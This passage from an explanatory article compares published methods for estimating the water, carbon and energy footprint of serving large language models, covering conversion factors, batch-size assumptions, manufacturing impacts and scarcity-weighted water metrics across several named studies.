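Morrison and colleagues calculated the footprint of developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the work ran on H100 GPUs in the Texan data centre, which circulates its cooling water in a closed loop and has a WUE of zero. They estimate that development consumed 15,887 cubic metres of water, of which 40 went into making the hardware and the rest into generating electricity. Google's method would have given zero because it counts only on-site water.

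This was a cluster for training, but a server answering requests in the same building would have the same conversion factors. (The total also includes data generation on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. The ratio of water to carbon is the same for that part as for the rest, so the researchers seem to have applied the Texan factors there too.)

Cooling without evaporation can use more electricity. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Google's data centres often use water for cooling because it reduces the energy overhead, and their average PUE is 1.09, compared with 1.2 at the Texan site, which avoids evaporation. If both ran on Texan electricity, the Texan site would need about 10% more energy and emit about 10% more carbon per request, but its total water use would be 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing instead of 2.56. Its higher PUE would cancel this water saving only if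 power stations used more than about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. The comparison is rough because the two PUEs may differ for reasons other than cooling.

Published conversion factors vary even more than the effect of request rate. The table applies five sets to the same 400-token answer. The last three come from Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*

| Factors | WUE (L/kWh) | PUE | Off-site water (L/kWh) | Low request rate | High request rate |
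|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on-site only | 1.15 | 1.09 | Not counted | 0.38 mL | 0.12 mL |
| Texan data centre | 0 | 1.2 | 1.29 | 0.51 mL | 0.16 mL |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.30 | 1.12 | 4.35 | 1.70 mL | 0.53 mL |
| Amazon Web Services | 0.18 | 1.14 | 5.11 | 1.97 mL | 0.61 mL |
| DeepSeek's own servers | 1.20 | 1.27 | 6.016 | 2.90 mL | 0.90 mL |

The water footprint of the same answer from the same server can range from 0.12 to 2.9 millilitres. Load accounts for a factor of 3.2, and the conversion factors account for a further factor of 7.7. In the last three rows, most of the water is used off-site, so the company's choice of cooling matters less than its electricity.

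Off-site water use varies partly because wind turbines and solar panels need far less water than power stations that boil it. The estimates also depend on accounting conventions, because reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose a lot of water to evaporation and analysts disagree about how much of that loss to assign to the electricity. Llopis-Garcia's accounting method gives results under two conventions for hydropower.

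### Estimating water from the speed of a public service

Companies rarely disclose how much energy their models use, so Jegham and colleagues inferred it for 30 models from how fast they respond. They took the delay before the first token and the number of tokens per second from public tests, then assumed a type of server and the fraction of its power in use. They also assumed that each server handles eight requests at a time, and assigned each request an eighth of the power for the duration of the request.

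For a large model, this comes to roughly 650 watts per request before counting the building's overhead. A short GPT-4o query, with a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer, came to 0.42 watt-hours. With the factors used for Microsoft's data centres, that is about 1.9 millilitres of water, of which only 0.1 is used on-site.

The batch size is the weakest assumption. Jegham and colleagues argue that providers keep batches below 16 so that answers arrive quickly, but only the providers know the actual sizes. In the researchers' check, doubling the batch from four to eight cut energy per query by about 45%, and doubling it again to 16 cut it by a further 43%. The same query would therefore use about 3.5 millilitres of water in a batch of four and 1.1 in a batch of 16.

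Assuming a fixed batch size can also make the estimate rise when the actual energy per request falls. Larger batches use less energy per request but slow each answer, and the method multiplies that longer time by the same share of power.

Jegham and colleagues estimate that a long query to DeepSeek-R1 uses over 200 millilitres of water on DeepSeek's own servers and 34 on Microsoft's. Most of that difference comes from the energy estimates, 29.1 and 7.4 watt-hours, which differ largely because of response speed. DeepSeek's servers may be less efficient, as the researchers conclude, but larger batches or longer queues would also slow responses and raise the estimate.

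Jegham and colleagues point out that their 0.42 watt-hours is close to Sam Altman's 0.34 for ChatGPT. But Altman's water figure, about 0.3 millilitres, is less than a sixth of the study's estimate. His two figures work out to 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would be plausible for cooling alone but is too low to include off-site water at the rate the researchers assume. Altman didn't say what his water figure covers.

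The paper's annual water totals for GPT-4o are also inconsistent with its own factors. It projects 1.33 to 1.58 million cubic metres of water in 2025, or 3.4 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The factors give 4.6 litres, so the totals should be about a third higher.

Some of the same researchers published a new method in September 2026. According to Llopis-Garcia, it compares each commercial model with the five most similar open models that others have measured, and infers the commercial model's batch size from its speed instead of assuming a batch size of eight for every model. It doesn't cover water.

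### Manufacturing impacts also depend on load

Making a GPU also causes emissions and uses water. Researchers usually spread these impacts over the hours of the GPU's working life. The share of one request is then

$$M = \frac{m \times G}{R_h}$$

where $m$ is the manufacturing impact per GPU-hour, $G$ is the number of GPUs in the server and $R_h$ is the number of requests it completes per hour. The top of the fraction is the same on a quiet day as on a busy one, so the impact per request falls in exact proportion to the number of requests.

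Morrison and colleagues assume a four-year life and use 13 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 3 millilitres of water per GPU-hour. They call these rough approximations, because GPU manufacturers don't publish the data. For the two-GPU server in the example, manufacturing would add 7.2 milligrams of carbon per answer at one request a second and 1.9 milligrams at sixteen. This carbon falls 3.7-fold, slightly more than the energy does, because the server's power rises a little with load while its manufacturing impact doesn't. Manufacturing would add less than 0.01 millilitres of water per answer at either rate.

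At Google, emissions per prompt from manufacturing and from fuel burned on site fell 36-fold in a year, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. These emissions are now about 30% of a median prompt's total (10 of 33 milligrams). Llopis-Garcia estimates that hardware accounts for only 2.8% of a mid-sized model's footprint, and data centre construction for another 1.3%.

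Much of the difference between the two shares comes from the emissions assumed for electricity. Google's percentage is high partly because its market-based emissions are low. With location-based emissions, the same 10 milligrams would be about 11% of the total. Llopis-Garcia uses the world-average grid.

Emissions from manufacturing hardware can occasionally change which set-up has the lowest carbon footprint. *Beyond Energy* (Shi, Shen and Ding, 2026) compared models and GPU configurations for a code-completion task in Norway. A 30-billion-parameter model on two H100s used 16.9% more energy per request than a 4-billion-parameter model on one, but caused lower carbon emissions overall. Norway's electricity is so clean that the extra energy added little carbon, and the larger model's higher throughput spread the manufacturing emissions over more requests. In all but 4 of the study's 882 settings,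 the same configuration was best for energy, carbon, water and harm to biodiversity.

### Weighting water by local scarcity

A litre of water matters more in a desert than in a wet region. SCARF, a method by Wu and colleagues, therefore multiplies a request's water use by local water stress, which is the ratio of water demand to supply in the surrounding river basin.

Researchers ran three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under vLLM on an H100, raising the request rate from 1 to 30 per second. They used the power and latency at the rate with the highest throughput to calculate the environmental impact of running the same requests at various Microsoft data centres.

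The results depended strongly on location and also on season. A request served in Quincy, Washington, had over 1,000 times the weighted impact of the same request in the places with the least water stress. The 7-billion-parameter model in Wyoming could have a higher impact than the 32-billion-parameter model in Illinois. Arizona's impact was lower than Wyoming's from January to March, but at times more than twice as high from April to June.

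SCARF's figures per request are for a busy server. On a quiet one, the energy and weighted water per request would be several times higher. Suppose the quiet server in the earlier example is in a basin with a water stress of 0.1 and the busy one is in a basin with a water stress of 0.4. Their weighted impacts would be 0.089 and 0.112 respectively, so the fourfold difference in water stress only slightly outweighs the difference in load.

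SCARF may also overstate the absolute values. It multiplies power by the time a request takes, and the paper describes no step that divides the power among the requests in a batch. If the power is that of the whole machine, the energy of the entire batch counts toward each request, and the result is many times too high. This wouldn't affect the comparison between locations, because the error would be the same everywhere.

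SCARF also weights off-site water use by the water stress at the data centre, although the power stations may be in a different river basin with more or less water stress.

How much weighted water use differs between sites depends heavily on the formula for the weight. Farid, Towkee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, use the same water-stress data source as Wu and colleagues, but convert the data to a weight between 1 and 11. Across nine data centre sites, their weighted water per request varied 11.8-fold, from 0.098 to 1.155 millilitre-equivalents. With SCARF, the weight can be close to zero in a wet basin, so ratios of 1,000 are possible. Neither formula is wrong, but a ratio between weighted figures isn't a ratio between volumes of water.

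Farid and colleagues' tool, which they call a water meter, estimates water use from GPU energy rather than measuring it. It reads a GPU's power once before and once after each answer, multiplies the average by the time taken to get the energy, and multiplies that by 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. All the requests ran on the same type of GPU, and the researchers assigned them to the nine sites only in the calculation. As they acknowledge, the variation between sites therefore follows directly from the weights. The figure for physical water is probably too low, because the 1.8 litres applies to each kilowatt-hour used by a whole data centre and they multiply it by GPU energy alone.

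### When energy, carbon and water favour different choices

At a given site and time, the configuration with the lowest energy per request also has the lowest operating carbon and water per request, because the same conversion factors apply to every configuration. This may not hold when comparing sites, because each site has its own factors.

Shi and colleagues examined this choice with a framework called PRISM, which covers energy, carbon, scarcity-weighted water and biodiversity. For each of six regions, they calculated the impact of one request to a 235-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s, using average factors for 2024. Energy use was lowest in Melbourne, carbon in Los Angeles, water impact in Kuala Lumpur and harm to biodiversity in Frankfurt.

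Choosing Melbourne for its low energy use would emit 194% more carbon than choosing Los Angeles and have 4,637% more water impact than choosing Kuala Lumpur. The other three sites would use at most 8.4% more energy than Melbourne, because the server uses the same energy everywhere and only PUE differs.

The researchers also simulated sending a day of Azure requests to 12 regions with limited capacity. When they minimised energy alone, the worst of the four impacts was typically 568% above its lowest possible value. PRISM, which tries to keep the worst of the four as small as possible, reduced this to 75%. An existing method that considers only carbon and water kept carbon within 23% of its minimum, but water was 158% above its minimum. PRISM reduced the water figure to 75% by allowing carbon to rise to 75% above its minimum.

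These comparisons assume that a given server set-up uses the same energy per request in every region, which is reasonable if the servers are equally busy. If they aren't, the difference in load can cancel out the advantage of cleaner electricity. Suppose electricity in a clean region emits 100 grams of carbon per kilowatt-hour and the server there is as quiet as the one in the earlier example, while electricity in another region emits 300 grams and the server there is the busy one. With the same PUE of 1.2, a request causes 39 milligrams of carbon in the clean region and 37 in the other.

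However, an operator can't decide where to send the next request from the average alone, because an extra request on a quiet server adds much less energy than that server's average per request. The operator would need to compare the additional energy at each site.

### Metered water and multiplication

None of these studies metered the water used for a request, or even by the server that handled it. They differ in how much of the energy they measured and in how closely their water factors match the site.

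| Study | Computing energy | Water factors |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Measured on machines in service | Google's annual average, on-site only |
| Morrison and colleagues | GPU power measured, rest of server estimated | Values from the site's operator and electricity supplier |
| Wu and colleagues | GPU and processor readings at peak throughput | Published averages for each location, weighted by scarcity |
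| Shi and colleagues | GPU measured, rest of server estimated | Regional averages, weighted by scarcity |
| Farid and colleagues | Two GPU power readings per request | One average for all sites, weighted by scarcity |
| Jegham and colleagues | Inferred from response speed | Company and regional averages |

Google's figure comes closest to metered water use, because the company knows how much water enters and leaves its data centres. But averaging over a year and many sites removes any link between the water and a particular request. The worked example with Luo and colleagues' server also calculates water use, multiplying the energy measured by the server's sensor by water factors from elsewhere.

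Most research on efficient serving doesn't convert energy into carbon or water. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* found that of 123 studies, 61 reported energy and 21 reported carbon, but only 5 reported PUE, WUE or water consumption. The review suggests this is because researchers can read energy from the hardware they use, but often don't have the operating data that environmental measures require. It left out studies that only compared or benchmarked systems without testing a way to save energy, so it doesn't count all the work on water.
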